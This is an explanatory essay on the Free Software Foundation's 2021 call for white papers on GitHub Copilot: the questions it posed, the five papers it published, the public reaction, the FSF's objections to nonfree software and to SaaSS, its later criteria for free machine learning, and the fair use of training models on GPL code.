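# The Free Software Foundation's 2021 call for white papers on GitHub Copilot

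## The call for papers, its terms and the reaction

On 28 July 2021, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US charity that campaigns for the freedom of computer users, called for white papers on the questions that GitHub Copilot raised for free software. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, had first shown the AI coding assistant to the public a month earlier. The FSF already considered Copilot "unacceptable and unjust", but it had no settled view on the remaining questions, which were mostly about copyright law. It offered $500 for each paper that it published.

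### Free software and copyleft

Free software is software whose users have four freedoms, whatever its price. The GNU Project, an operating-system project sponsored by the FSF, numbers them from zero: (0) to run the program, (1) to study and change its source code, (2) to pass on exact copies and (3) to pass on altered versions. Source code is the text programmers write, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. Software that denies its users any of these freedoms is called nonfree or proprietary. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the term "open source" reflects a different philosophy, but nearly all open source programs are also free.

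An author could make a program free by giving up the copyright. But, as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, somebody else could then change the program and distribute the result as a proprietary product, and the people who receive that version would lose the freedoms the author intended. Under copyleft, the author prevents this by keeping the copyright and letting anyone use and change the work on condition that distributed versions carry the same freedoms. The best-known copyleft licence for software is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the FSF publishes. A variant, the AGPL, also requires anyone who runs a modified version for others over a network to offer those users its source code. Permissive licences such as Apache 2 and BSD, by contrast, let recipients put the code into proprietary products and require little beyond keeping the notices.

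In December 2008 the FSF sued Cisco, which was shipping GPL-licensed components with its Linksys products, over these conditions. The two settled the following May, with a donation from Cisco and continuing reviews of its licence compliance. Such a suit works because a copyleft licence is enforced through copyright. The licence grants permission on a condition, which binds only people who need the permission. When Copilot appeared, the FSF suspected that no court had yet considered whether a company needs that permission to train an AI model on copylefted code.

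### Copilot in its first month

GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June. The tool suggested whole lines or entire functions as a programmer typed. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data contained a much larger share of public source code than that of GPT-3, the company's general text model. At launch, Copilot was an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and was available only to a small group of testers (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that a paid product would follow if the preview went well.

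GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, a page from later in the preview, describes how Copilot worked. The extension sent GitHub's service comments and code from the file on the programmer's screen, along with some material from neighbouring files. Codex then generated a suggestion, which the programmer could accept, reject or edit. The model could process only a small amount of text at a time, so the service truncated files longer than a few hundred lines. GitHub tested Copilot on Python functions from open source projects by removing the body of each function and having Copilot fill it in. Copilot got 43% right on the first attempt and 57% within ten attempts.

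Copilot was trained on "billions of lines of public code", some of it under copyleft licences. On 9 July Tsai added a report from Nora Tindall to *GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, a running collection of reactions. Tindall said GitHub's support staff had confirmed to her by email that the company had used all public code on GitHub, whatever the licence. In the same collection, Rian Hunter objected that Copilot put code derived from copyrighted sources into customers' software without telling the customers about the original licence.

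Ian Kelling, who works for the FSF, had a different complaint, about who controls the program. In a 15 July comment in *GitHub is my copilot* at LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, Kelling (2021) called the tool Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS). This is the FSF's term for using someone else's server to do computing that you could do with your own copy of a program. His complaint would apply even if GitHub had written all the training data itself.

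### The announcement and its nine questions

Two weeks later, Donald Robertson, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, addressed both complaints in its announcement, *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot* (Robertson, 2021). According to the FSF, he has a law degree and more than ten years' experience in its Licensing and Compliance Lab. He gave two grounds for the verdict against Copilot: it required nonfree software (Visual Studio, or parts of Visual Studio Code), and it was Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS). He called these "settled questions as far as we are concerned" but left open whether GitHub had infringed anyone's copyright.

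The FSF had received many inquiries on that point, and Robertson grouped them by who had asked. Developers wanted to know whether training a neural network on their software could be fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying and that courts judge by four statutory factors. Programmers considering Copilot wondered whether its snippets might infringe copyright. Activists asked whether it was unfair for a proprietary software company to build a service on their work, even if the law allowed it. The nine questions he then listed cover the first two concerns in detail but not fairness, though he said that any topic related to Copilot's effect on free software might be in scope.

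Two of the questions concern training:

- Does Copilot's training on public repositories infringe copyright, or is it fair use?
- If Copilot learns from AGPL-covered code, does it infringe the AGPL?

If training is fair use, GitHub needed no licence for it, and the AGPL's conditions do not apply at that stage.

Two more ask about the trained model, meaning the numerical parameters that result from training together with the structure that uses them:

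- Is the model a compiled version of the training data, or is it something else, such as source code that users can modify by doing further training?
- Is the model under copyright, and if so, who holds it?

The word "compiled" matters because the GPL treats a compiled program as another form of the same work and requires whoever distributes it to make the source available.

The largest group, of four, deals with Copilot's output and with compliance:

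- How likely is the output to give rise to actionable claims over GPL-licensed works?
- How can developers make sure that code to which they hold the copyright is protected against violations by Copilot?
- If Copilot does generate code that violates a free software licence, how can the copyright holder find out?
- Is there a way for developers who use Copilot to comply with licences like the GPL?

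Three of these concern copyright holders who fear copying. Only the last concerns programmers who have accepted a suggestion and want to stay within the law, and many free software developers belong to both groups.

The remaining question is whether ethical advocacy organisations like the FSF should argue for changes in copyright law. Robertson did not say whether those changes should strengthen or weaken copyright. The choice is harder for the FSF than for most campaigners, since any rule that strengthens the GPL will usually strengthen proprietary licences as well.

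Papers could be up to 3,000 words long, and the FSF would also consider requests to fund further research leading to a later paper. It preferred papers written for the free software community but would consider papers for lawyers. Authors had to send an anonymised copy for the reviewers in an editable free format, which excluded Microsoft's DOC and DOCX, and give their names in a separate document. The deadline was 10 a.m. Eastern time on 23 August 2021, which gave authors 26 days. The FSF promised to notify authors of its decisions by 20 September.

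### Twenty-two papers, five published

The FSF published its selection on 24 February 2022, five months after the notification date. Craig Topham, its copyright and licensing associate, emailed the result to supporters the next day. Topham (2022), in *Publication of the FSF-funded white papers on questions around Copilot*, reported that an anonymous review had picked five of the twenty-two submissions. Under the announced terms, the five earned $2,500 in total. He listed the papers alphabetically by title, without ranking them.

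| Authors | Position | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Robert F.J. Seddon | Honorary fellow, University of Durham | *Copilot, copying, commons, community, culture* |
| John A. Rothchild and Daniel H. Rothchild | Professor of law, Wayne State University; PhD candidate, University of California, Berkeley | *Copyright implications of the use of code repositories to train a machine learning model* |
| Bradley M. Kuhn | Policy fellow, Software Freedom Conservancy | *If software is my copilot, who programmed my software?* |
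| Darren Abramson and Ali Emami | Associate professor, Dalhousie University; assistant professor, Brock University | *Interpreting docstrings without common sense* |
| Stuart Fitzpatrick | Doctoral candidate, Western Sydney University | *On the nature of AI code copilots* |

The Rothchilds' paper is not assessed here. John Rothchild was the only one of the seven authors whose listed post was in law, although nearly all the questions were legal. Kuhn's employer, the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), is a separate US non-profit that supports free software projects and enforces copyleft licences. It was working on the same problem at the same time. According to the timeline in LibrePlanet's *Copilot Watch Group*, the SFC posted Kuhn's essay on its site on 3 February and announced a committee on the copyleft implications of AI-assisted programming on 23 February.

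Topham wrote that the FSF "may or may not agree" with the opinions in the papers, and that it had chosen them because they advanced discussion of important questions and did so clearly. The FSF declined to summarise the papers or to elaborate on its "developing positions" until it had learned more from the community. It did not say whether training on GPL code was lawful.

Two authors whose papers were not selected put them online. One of them, the programmer Gavin Howard, had decided not to write a paper until an FSF employee encouraged him, and he then had five days left. He called the result "subpar" and did not blame the FSF for not choosing it. He was also drafting licences meant to "poison the well for machine learning", but he warned people not to use them until a lawyer had reviewed and fixed them.

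The other paper, math-a3k's *On Github's Copilot copyright concerns* (2023), sided with GitHub. math-a3k argued that training estimates the parameters of a statistical model, which then no longer needs the data, so training resembles neither compiling a program nor linking one program to another. math-a3k also argued that anyone should be free to extract knowledge from what they can see, and that training on public data should count as fair use. On the activists' question about fairness, math-a3k reasoned that a teacher who studies the best free software projects and then teaches what she has learned to a proprietary company's staff does nothing wrong, and that the same is true of a company doing this at scale.

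The argument holds only if Copilot's suggestions are general patterns abstracted from many programs. math-a3k admitted that outsiders could not check this while the service stayed closed, and proposed testing it from outside by feeding Copilot one codebase after another, as if someone were typing it, and counting how often the suggestions appeared in other projects.

### How people took it

Much of the press led with the FSF's verdict. Visual Studio Magazine's *FSF Calls for Papers on 'Unacceptable and Unjust' GitHub Copilot*, published the day after the call, explained the FSF's two settled objections and reprinted eight of the nine questions, leaving out the one on changing the law. The podcast and news site Changelog linked to the announcement under the headline *Free Software Foundations declares GitHub Copilot "unacceptable and unjust"*. A year later, when the SFC urged developers to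 leave GitHub, Visual Studio Magazine's *Another Open Source Group Blasts GitHub Copilot, Advocates Leaving GitHub* (2022) still quoted the same three words. By contrast, LWN's editor jake (2021) posted a short notice, under the call's own title, that quoted the open questions and left out the verdict. GitHub replied that it was keen to discuss standards with developers, but this did not answer either of the FSF's settled objections, which were about nonfree software and control of the server.

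In comment threads, readers argued over whether the FSF was trying to restrict people. The comments cited here are examples and don't measure overall opinion. Under Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Will Fund Papers on Issues Around Microsoft's 'GitHub Copilot'*, the first commenter told the FSF to get on with making software free instead of "looking for new ways to restrict it". Another saw the call as an attack on a tool that helps people write better code faster. A developer who preferred the Apache 2 licence made the same complaint about copyleft itself, saying that restriction is what the FSF means by freedom.

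The FSF's defenders on Slashdot answered that copyleft exists for software users, and that limits on developers are necessary to keep code from being made proprietary. One was sure the FSF would accept Copilot if its output, which came from free code, could be released only as free code. Someone replied that the FSF had never set that condition for GCC, its own compiler, which people use every day to build proprietary programs. That is a fair point about the FSF's pragmatism, but the comparison is limited because a compiler translates the user's own source code, while Copilot drew on other people's.

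Some critics objected to a position the FSF had not taken. One Slashdot reader thought the FSF was saying that anyone who reads GPL code must put their own code under the GPL. Robertson had asked what the law was and left the answer open, and the two grounds for his verdict would still hold if a court ruled that training is legal. But the suspicion had some basis, since asking how developers can protect their code "against violations generated by Copilot" implies that there will be violations.

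Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who works on copyright, had expressed a better version of the worry before the call. As Tsai recorded, she was astonished that demands for the broadest possible reading of copyright were now coming from the free software community. One of Tsai's readers was not surprised, saying the FSF had always backed strong copyright for use against people who strip freedoms from its work. The dispute resumed at LWN in July 2022, in the comments on a story about the SFC. One commenter argued that abolishing copyright would not make software free, because companies could still keep their source code secret. In reply, a reader called SLi, in *Why is Copilot so bad?* (2022), asked whether it was wise to stop people from building AI models, including free ones, from public data, and called the idea "copyright maximalism".

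SLi's question seems to me the one the FSF most needed answered, and it is close to the ninth question on Robertson's list.

Box of Cables' *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress* also criticized the FSF, but for objecting to too little. It argued that the FSF did not really dispute Copilot's legality and was raising vague concerns to please its donors. But the FSF did not concede that Copilot was legal by withholding a view on the matter, and the nine questions it asked were specific.

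The papers themselves got a thinner response. In the comments on Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Announces Five Papers Exploring Microsoft's 'GitHub Copilot'* (2022), one reader found real information only in the paper on docstrings, the short descriptions programmers write inside their code. Another had learned a few things and expected a long conversation about how small a piece of a work must be before copying it is fair. A third warned that the free software movement would die if it became an obstacle to progress. Someone replied that a company's legal department sees an unknown risk of infringement in the same tool. Much of the rest of the thread was an argument about online games.

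Devin Ulibarri (2022), the FSF's outreach and communications coordinator, wrote to the LibrePlanet mailing list, a forum for free software supporters, on 25 February to ask for discussion and "an action plan". He said that he had not known what Copilot was before he read the papers, and that they had persuaded him that such projects were a real threat to copyleft. When he sent a reminder on 3 March, an archive of the thread showed three messages, all from FSF staff. That day the FSF held a question-and-answer session with Seddon on IRC, a text chat system, and a general discussion of the papers followed on 7 March. Supporters and staff also set up the Copilot Watch Group on the LibrePlanet wiki to collect research and follow developments. The last event on its page is a talk on 30 May 2023 about BigCode, a project for open research on AI systems that generate code.

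## Why the FSF called Copilot unacceptable and unjust

The FSF had two settled objections to Copilot, neither of which depended on copyright. The objections were that Copilot required nonfree software and that it was Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS). Robertson stated both in one sentence without arguing for them. The FSF had been making the arguments for years, mostly in essays by Richard Stallman, who founded it in 1985.

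### The nonfree editor

Stallman argues in *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues* that a program that denies you any of the four freedoms does you an injustice "simply because it is nonfree". If you can reach a service only through such a program, using the service means giving up your freedom. Copilot needed a nonfree editor, so every user suffered this injustice, however good its suggestions were.

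The remedy is for the copyright holder to release the same source code under a free licence. Microsoft did part of this in 2025, when it published the code of the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code under the permissive MIT licence. But that extension is a client, so publishing its code gives nobody control over what happens on the server. Stallman treats the client software as "logically separate" from the service behind it.

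### Service as a Software Substitute

The argument against SaaSS, or using someone else's server in place of your own copy of a program, starts from the claim that people should control their own computing. Stallman explains in *Who does that server really serve?* that you can control a free program someone else wrote because you can change your copy, but you can't change a service someone else runs. He therefore considers SaaSS equivalent to a nonfree program with surveillance features and a universal back door. The comparison fits Copilot because the extension sent the programmer's code to GitHub, and GitHub could replace the model at any time.

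Most online services are not SaaSS because they are mainly for communicating or publishing, which a program running alone on your own computer could not do. By this test, publishing a repository on GitHub is not SaaSS, but having Copilot finish a function in a private file is SaaSS because nobody else needs to be involved.

Stallman (2015) revised his essay to clarify that it makes no difference whether the server runs free software. Nonfree programs on a server mainly wrong the operator, who runs them. Publishing all of GitHub's server code would not have made Copilot acceptable to the FSF.

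In 2021 Copilot's users had no copy of Codex to run instead. Stallman's definition still covers them, because he compares the service with a "hypothetical program" and tells people to avoid any service where a program would do "in principle". In practice, though, following his advice to switch to a free program meant going without such a service. One could also argue that a rented server doesn't replace computing people could do themselves if their computers are too weak to run a large model. That defence is much stronger when the model is free to download, because users could then buy the hardware or move to another host, options Copilot's users didn't have.

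### Three variations on Copilot

If a programmer reaches the same remote model from a free editor, the complaint about nonfree client software no longer applies, but the complaint about SaaSS does. This case came up in August 2023, when the developers of Emacs, GNU's own editor, discussed language models. Stallman (2023) did not recall a rule against features that connect to servers whose code is unreleased. But he writes in his essay on network services that free systems should not depend on SaaSS, suggest it or encourage its use. Emacs developers may apparently build the connection but shouldn't recommend it, a distinction that is hard to maintain once the feature is in the menu.

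A programmer who downloads a model and runs it at home is not using SaaSS, but the model's licence may still forbid certain uses. In the same email, Stallman tentatively concluded that a model should carry a free licence because it is part of what controls the system's behaviour. He didn't think it crucial whether a model counts as data or as something like compiled code. Every model he had heard of was either available only on a server or under a licence that restricted freedom 0, the freedom to run the program for any purpose.

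Neither of Robertson's objections clearly applies to a local model with free code, a free licence and undisclosed training data. Its user can run, share and further train it, but can't find out what it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. In 2021 the FSF was still asking whether a model is more like source code or a compiled program, and it did not say until October 2024 that such a system is not free.

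### Is nonfree software unjust?

The FSF's argument assumes that software wrongs its users when it denies them control over it, and many programmers reject that premise. They think a developer who reads the terms, pays for the tool and can cancel next month has not been wronged, because she chose to give up some control to save time.

Stallman's usual reply is that such consent comes from habit. In an email interview, *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* (Hall, 2026), he said that when he started the GNU Project in 1983, most users had learned to see software companies' power as legitimate, and it rarely occurred to them that things could be otherwise. That may well be true of the general public, but it is a weak reply in Copilot's case because Copilot's users are programmers, many of whom know what free software is and write it themselves.

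A better reply is that the harm also falls on other people. A commenter answering the Software Freedom Conservancy on social media wrote that generative AI is meant to move the means of production from developers to the owners of models. If so, one developer's consent isn't enough, because other developers lose bargaining power whether or not they agreed. But this claim about economic effects needs evidence, and the FSF's premise was supposed to hold without any.

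Even people who use the GPL disagree about how much access to source code matters. Boddie (2016), in *Defending the 99%*, described a dispute over enforcing the Linux kernel's licence. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and others held that contributions from companies matter more than whether users get to see the source code. Jonas Öberg suggested that Torvalds wanted to benefit the 99% and his opponent the 1%, presumably because few users will ever modify a kernel. Boddie found the claim remarkable. Someone who values the GPL as Torvalds does would ask whether Copilot brings in more and better code, and would care little about the nonfree editor.

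Others accept the FSF's premise but not its conclusion that people should refuse to use Copilot. In the Conservancy's thread, one participant recalled taking "ridiculously unpragmatic stances" early in their career and now preferred to use "the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor". That would include using a proprietary assistant to write free software.

### Fairness to the people who wrote the code

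The activists' worry about fairness, which Robertson reported, also applies to developers who never chose GitHub. The FSF urges developers to host their code elsewhere, but other people often mirror it on GitHub.

The FSF can't object to Copilot merely because a company profits from it. Freedom 0 applies to businesses as much as to anyone else, and they have long made money from free software. If Copilot is unfair, it must be for another reason. Seddon, in *Copilot, Copying, Commons, Community, Culture*, looked for that reason in Copilot's effect on a community, because people can only occasionally trace a suggestion to a particular author. He did not think the people who put code on GitHub form a single collective victim, but he thought that treating them as unconnected individuals overlooks the fact that publishing code for others to use is a public-spirited act within a culture that values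 such acts.

Seddon compared programmers to Indigenous peoples whose art or knowledge of medicinal plants companies have turned into products. The World Intellectual Property Organization has been trying for years to agree on whether those peoples should own such knowledge or be compensated for its use. Intellectual property law serves them badly because it requires an individual author with an original idea. Seddon acknowledged that the parallel is limited, since programmers share no lineage or land, and traditional knowledge is usually too old for copyright or patent protection, while the code on GitHub is not. In both cases, though, a company gathers know-how that people were sharing as a gift and sells it back to them.

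Seddon used two distinctions from Peter Drahos, a theorist of intellectual property, to consider what remedy might fit. A community is inclusive if all humanity belongs to it and exclusive if it has membership criteria. It is positive if its members own the commons jointly and negative if nobody owns it.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Everyone in the world owns a share | Anyone may take items, but nobody may take the whole |
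| Exclusive | The members own it together | Members may take items, but nobody may take the whole |

Seddon found no enforceable way to define the members of an exclusive community on GitHub, although the model seems to fit because somebody holds the copyright in nearly every piece of code there. The candidates ranged from people with code under their own accounts to people who once compiled a "Hello world" program. A guild of programmers with collective rights would also be hard to reconcile with software freedom, since it would add a second layer of property on top of copyright. Drahos warned that under negative community, the commons can become a "hunting ground for the economically strong and the technologically capable" when technology allows new kinds of taking.

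GitHub could reply that it has taken nothing away, since all the public code is still available under the same licences. Seddon's answer was that people can share knowledge without losing any, but the same isn't true of economic strength, because being strong means being stronger than somebody else. People who shared their code to make everyone more capable may be disappointed to find that they have enriched an already rich middleman.

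This explains the disappointment better than it proves that anyone was wronged, because a gift to mankind is also a gift to Microsoft. The complaint is stronger from developers who chose copyleft, because they attached a condition to the gift. Those who chose a BSD licence had already agreed to proprietary reuse.

Seddon himself was more worried about the remedy of giving GitHub's users a collective right over their code. It would strengthen the case for giving such rights to ethnic groups with similar claims. Unlike copyright, a collective right might never expire, and it could become another way to enclose the public domain. He asked "copyright minimalists", who include many free software supporters, at least not to bring about that outcome by accident.

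The FSF has since asked for freedom in return, rather than a collective right. In March 2026, it urged the AI company Anthropic to share its training inputs and models with users, as Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reported. That November, the FSF's blog published O'Brien's (2026) *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* Swartz, an activist, helped create Markdown, a text format that AI companies now use heavily. He faced prosecution and possibly decades in prison for downloading millions of academic articles, and O'Brien contrasted this with the treatment of companies that profit from collecting human knowledge on a vast scale. In its summary of the article, the FSF asks those companies to give users freedom and control. The FSF's position is consistent, but it offers nothing to authors who wanted to be asked first.

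### Secrecy and science

Abramson and Emami (2021), in *Interpreting docstrings without using common sense*, made the more practical complaint that closed models are poor science and work poorly as pair programmers. GitHub marketed Copilot as a pair programmer. A partner in pair programming spots hidden problems, questions your assumptions and suggests better solutions, but Copilot built on whatever the programmer had assumed. In one example they cited, the docstring asked for a function that would optionally compress a file, and Copilot wrote one that always did. A single sample generated by Codex passed its test about 28% of the time (its pass@1 score), and outsiders could not see why some prompts worked and others failed.

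They argued that secrecy didn't even improve performance. In criminal justice, for example, simple models based on age and criminal history had predicted reoffending as accurately as black-box models. For language, they offered their own results on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word and take common sense to tell apart. In one pair, Frank is upset with Tom because the toaster that one had bought from the other didn't work, which makes sense only if Frank was the buyer.

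Their method needs a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They hid each word of the sentence in turn, took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the missing word, and added up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid S \text{ without } w_i)$$

The model's answer is the sentence with the higher total, called its pseudo-log-likelihood. ALBERT, a public model far smaller than GPT-3, scored 81.05% on the original Winograd set and 76.71% on Winogrande, a much larger crowd-sourced set, with no training on either task. Its Winogrande score was higher than the one reported for GPT-3 without task-specific examples. GPT-3 did better on the original set, but OpenAI had acknowledged that some of the test sentences were also in GPT-3's training data.

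From this Abramson and Emami concluded that models of the GPT type, which read text in one direction only, were falling behind. They called Codex and Copilot "a sunk-cost fallacy reified into a product" and expected the best alternatives to come from free software. The forecast proved wrong. GPT-type models became very capable programmers, and the strongest are proprietary. The evidence was also too thin for such a large claim, since choosing between two sentences is very different from writing a program.

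Their complaint that outsiders couldn't check the results has held up better. Nobody outside OpenAI could find out how much overlap with the training data had raised GPT-3's Winograd score, and the same doubt applies to any test of a model whose training data is secret. They also proposed an assistant that would look up existing examples and show the programmer the source and an explanation. Microsoft already had a similar, little-known tool. Users would have learned more from such an assistant and known whose code they were looking at.

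But the argument that free software is better because openness produces better models was risky for the FSF, since a better closed model would be a counterexample. Stallman's objection to SaaSS avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on Copilot working badly.

### What would make a machine learning system free

On 22 October 2024 the FSF announced a working group on the question and a preliminary answer. According to its monthly newsletter, the *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the software in a free machine learning application must be free, and the training data and the scripts that process it must respect all users in line with the four freedoms. Three days later, the Software Freedom Conservancy published *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), with a joint statement from the committee it had set up after Copilot.

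The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, took a different course that month with a definition of open source AI that did not require developers to release all their training data. The newsletter carried Kuhn's criticism that the Initiative, seeing no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, had not insisted on reproducibility. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the Initiative's own forum, welcomed the FSF's stricter line and argued that most of the work on many nonfree models seems to go into collecting and curating the data, so outsiders who lack it can't really collaborate.

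The FSF explained its thinking in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, who now has Robertson's old post as licensing and compliance manager, called that thinking a work in progress. They said the non-software parts of a machine learning system have no equivalent of source code. They also said users may need the training and testing data, along with settings such as the learning rate and batch size, to study or change the system, and should be able to retrain the model from scratch.

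Siewicz argued for retraining from scratch because, as far as he knew, further training can't remove a bias the model has already learned. A few minutes later, the Free Software Foundation's speakers listed whether it can as an open question. If it can, the case for full retraining would be weaker, but users would still need the training data to study the model.

They answered the objection that nobody could release the data behind a large language model by saying that most machine learning need not look like that, and that the FSF wanted a standard to last forty years. Under that standard, a system would be either free or nonfree. They did consider the idea of a "free but trapped" system, borrowed from the time when a free program written in Java could still need a nonfree Java platform to run. A model might be similarly trapped if the law prevented its developers from releasing the data.

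The hardest case raised by the audience was a system that detects images of child sexual abuse, which has to learn from images that nobody should publish. The speakers said they were asking themselves whether a nonfree system might sometimes be morally justifiable, but would not give an answer. This doubt is notable from an organisation that had called Copilot unjust partly because it needed a nonfree editor. If the FSF accepted such exceptions, it would still classify these systems as nonfree but would no longer always consider it wrong to use them.

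The FSF staff were firmer when someone asked about environmental damage. They said the FSF could not add a limit on it to the criteria, even if the staff might welcome one, because a system with such a restriction would no longer be free. In April 2026 the FSF applied the same reasoning to "Responsible AI" licences (RAIL), which let people use a model except for listed purposes such as surveillance and crime prediction. In *RAIL*, wxie (2026) relayed the summary that any licence that denies users their freedom is nonfree and unethical by definition.

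Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quoted a second argument, that these licences leave out what users need in order to control their computing:

- the complete training inputs
- the training configuration settings
- the trained model
- the source code of the software for training, testing and running it

The FSF preferred to fight injustice by other means, including public support for freedom-respecting tools and stronger enforcement of copyleft. Slashdot readers objected that the GPL is also a list of restrictions. It is, but its conditions mostly apply when people distribute the software, and it lets them run the program for any purpose. Another reader worried that governments could put AI on armed drones. The FSF's answer to that concern is weaker, because copyleft does nothing to prevent it.

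It is also doubtful that a use restriction would stop them. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who examined one such licence in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wondered how far the licence's drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they only wanted to express concern.

At FOSDEM, the speakers had set no deadline for the final criteria but said the work would not take years. In October 2026, Jesień Linuksowa's *Jesienne modelobranie* (2026) advertised a session at a Linux conference in Kraków where Siewicz would teach people to tell free language models from open ones. The final criteria do not seem to have appeared, and the 1 December issue of the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) did not list them among its news.

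## Training on GPL code and the status of the trained model

Robertson had left open whether GitHub infringed anyone's copyright. That depends on whether training copies protected code, whether fair use excuses that copying, and whether the finished model is itself a "work based on" the code. The GPL uses that phrase for a work that copies or adapts covered code in a way that needs copyright permission. If copyright law already allows what GitHub did, the GPL's conditions don't apply.

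In *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, Kuhn quoted Nat Friedman's 2021 statement of GitHub's position that "training ML systems on public data is fair use" and "the output belongs to the operator". That June, Kuhn and his colleagues at the Software Freedom Conservancy asked Friedman and others at Microsoft for legal references and got none. They also asked why Microsoft hadn't trained Copilot on its own proprietary code, such as Office. Microsoft promised an answer but had not given one when the essay came out. The question is awkward for Microsoft, but a company can believe training is lawful and still not want to risk leaking secret code.

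### Does training copy code?

GitHub had to copy code to train on it, if only into a computer's memory. Reda (2021) argued in a July essay that this copying should not matter. Someone who reads a book in a shop does not infringe copyright, and in Reda's view copyright law applies to machine reading only because computers must copy whatever they process. If every technical copy needed permission, people would need a licence to hear music through digital hearing aids.

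The analogy is a good reason to excuse the copying, but it doesn't show that no copying happens. EU law has allowed temporary technical copies since 2001, and a 2019 directive also allows lasting copies for text and data mining, though rightsholders can use machine-readable means to opt out of commercial mining. Reda concluded that scraping GPL code is legal in Europe regardless of the licence's terms. US law has no such exception, so GitHub needs either permission or a fair use defence there.

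GitHub may have permission to train on the code it hosts. Rothchild and Rothchild, in *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, pointed out that GitHub's terms of service let it copy users' code and "analyze it on our servers". But they thought a court might find the terms ambiguous, because before Copilot, users probably took "analyze" to mean things like indexing code for search. The terms also can't cover everything on the site, because people often upload programs that others wrote, and they can't grant GitHub rights they don't have.

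The GPL itself may also permit training. Version 3 lets anyone make and run copies without conditions as long as they don't pass the copies on. A company that copies GPLv3 code onto its own servers to train a model has arguably done only what the licence allows. If so, copyleft developers have a weaker complaint about training than people who published code with no licence, and their case depends on the model and its output.

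### The four factors

Without permission, GitHub would have to rely on fair use. US courts decide it by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work

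Rothchild and Rothchild thought that Copilot's training was probably fair use. They argued that GitHub uses code for a different purpose from the developer's. A developer might write code to sort a list, for example, while GitHub uses it to teach a model to write code. They compared this with a 2009 case, *A.V. v. iParadigms*, in which a court allowed a plagiarism-detection service to keep students' essays because it used them for a different purpose than the students did. When considering the nature of the copied work, courts have sometimes favoured copying that helps people write new software. GitHub presumably copied whole repositories, but courts have accepted the copying of entire works when the purpose required it.

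Much depends on how a court describes the purpose of the training. Teaching a model seems very different from sorting a list, but the model is meant to write code that does things like sort lists. Fitzpatrick, in *On the Nature of AI Code Copilots*, stressed that Copilot was a commercial product and thought that this factor, considered alone, almost certainly made it infringing. Courts weigh it with other factors, however, and commercial users have won fair use cases.

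The market factor is hard to apply to free software because a developer who gives a program away can't easily show lost sales. Some developers do sell proprietary licences to companies that can't accept the GPL, and they could lose business if Copilot wrote a substitute for their program. Developers could also claim lost fees for the use of their code in training, but Rothchild and Rothchild noted that this argument is circular, because a developer can charge for training only if it isn't fair use. Some courts therefore count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

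### Kuhn's reply to GitHub

Kuhn wrote most of his essay between June and August 2021 and revised it before publication. His main point was that a defendant sued for copyright infringement has to prove fair use, because it is an affirmative defence. He refused to "do these companies' job for them" by explaining why Copilot's training wasn't fair use, and advised other activists to save their counterarguments for court.

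He also thought GitHub had almost no precedent to cite. The only US case he considered close was *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which an appeals court let Google scan entire books so that people could search them and see short snippets. Reda thought the same case had settled the legality of scraping in the United States. Kuhn's reading is more careful, because Google's product helped people find books and did not replace them. The equivalent for code would be a search tool that led programmers to a repository, where they could follow its licence, whereas Copilot wrote the code for them.

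But Kuhn went too far when he wrote that this case "begins and ends" the list. In *Google v. Oracle*, decided in April 2021, the Supreme Court held that Google's use of code from Java in Android was fair use. That case didn't involve machine learning, but it was the Court's most important ruling on fair use of software, and it came out before Kuhn started writing. He also left out *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), which resembles training more closely. Accolade copied the code of a Sega game to study it and make its own games compatible with Sega's console, and the court held that this was fair use.

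Neither Google v. Oracle nor Sega v. Accolade settles the matter for GitHub. Google copied Java's declaring code, roughly the names by which programmers call its functions, and wrote its own implementing code to carry them out. Copilot's training data was full of implementing code, which copyright protects more strongly. Accolade wanted to learn how to connect to a console, a narrower aim than GitHub's, which was to learn how to write programs in general.

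### What courts have decided since

The first US court rulings on AI training, in 2025, concerned books and legal summaries rather than code. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company over books it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that the training was a transformative fair use, but that fair use did not cover the company's library of pirated books. Peters notes in *Copyright Meets the Colossus* that the later settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered.

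The *Bartz* ruling on training helps GitHub, which didn't need pirated copies because developers had uploaded the code to its servers themselves. But the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, whereas Copilot sometimes reproduced code from its training data.

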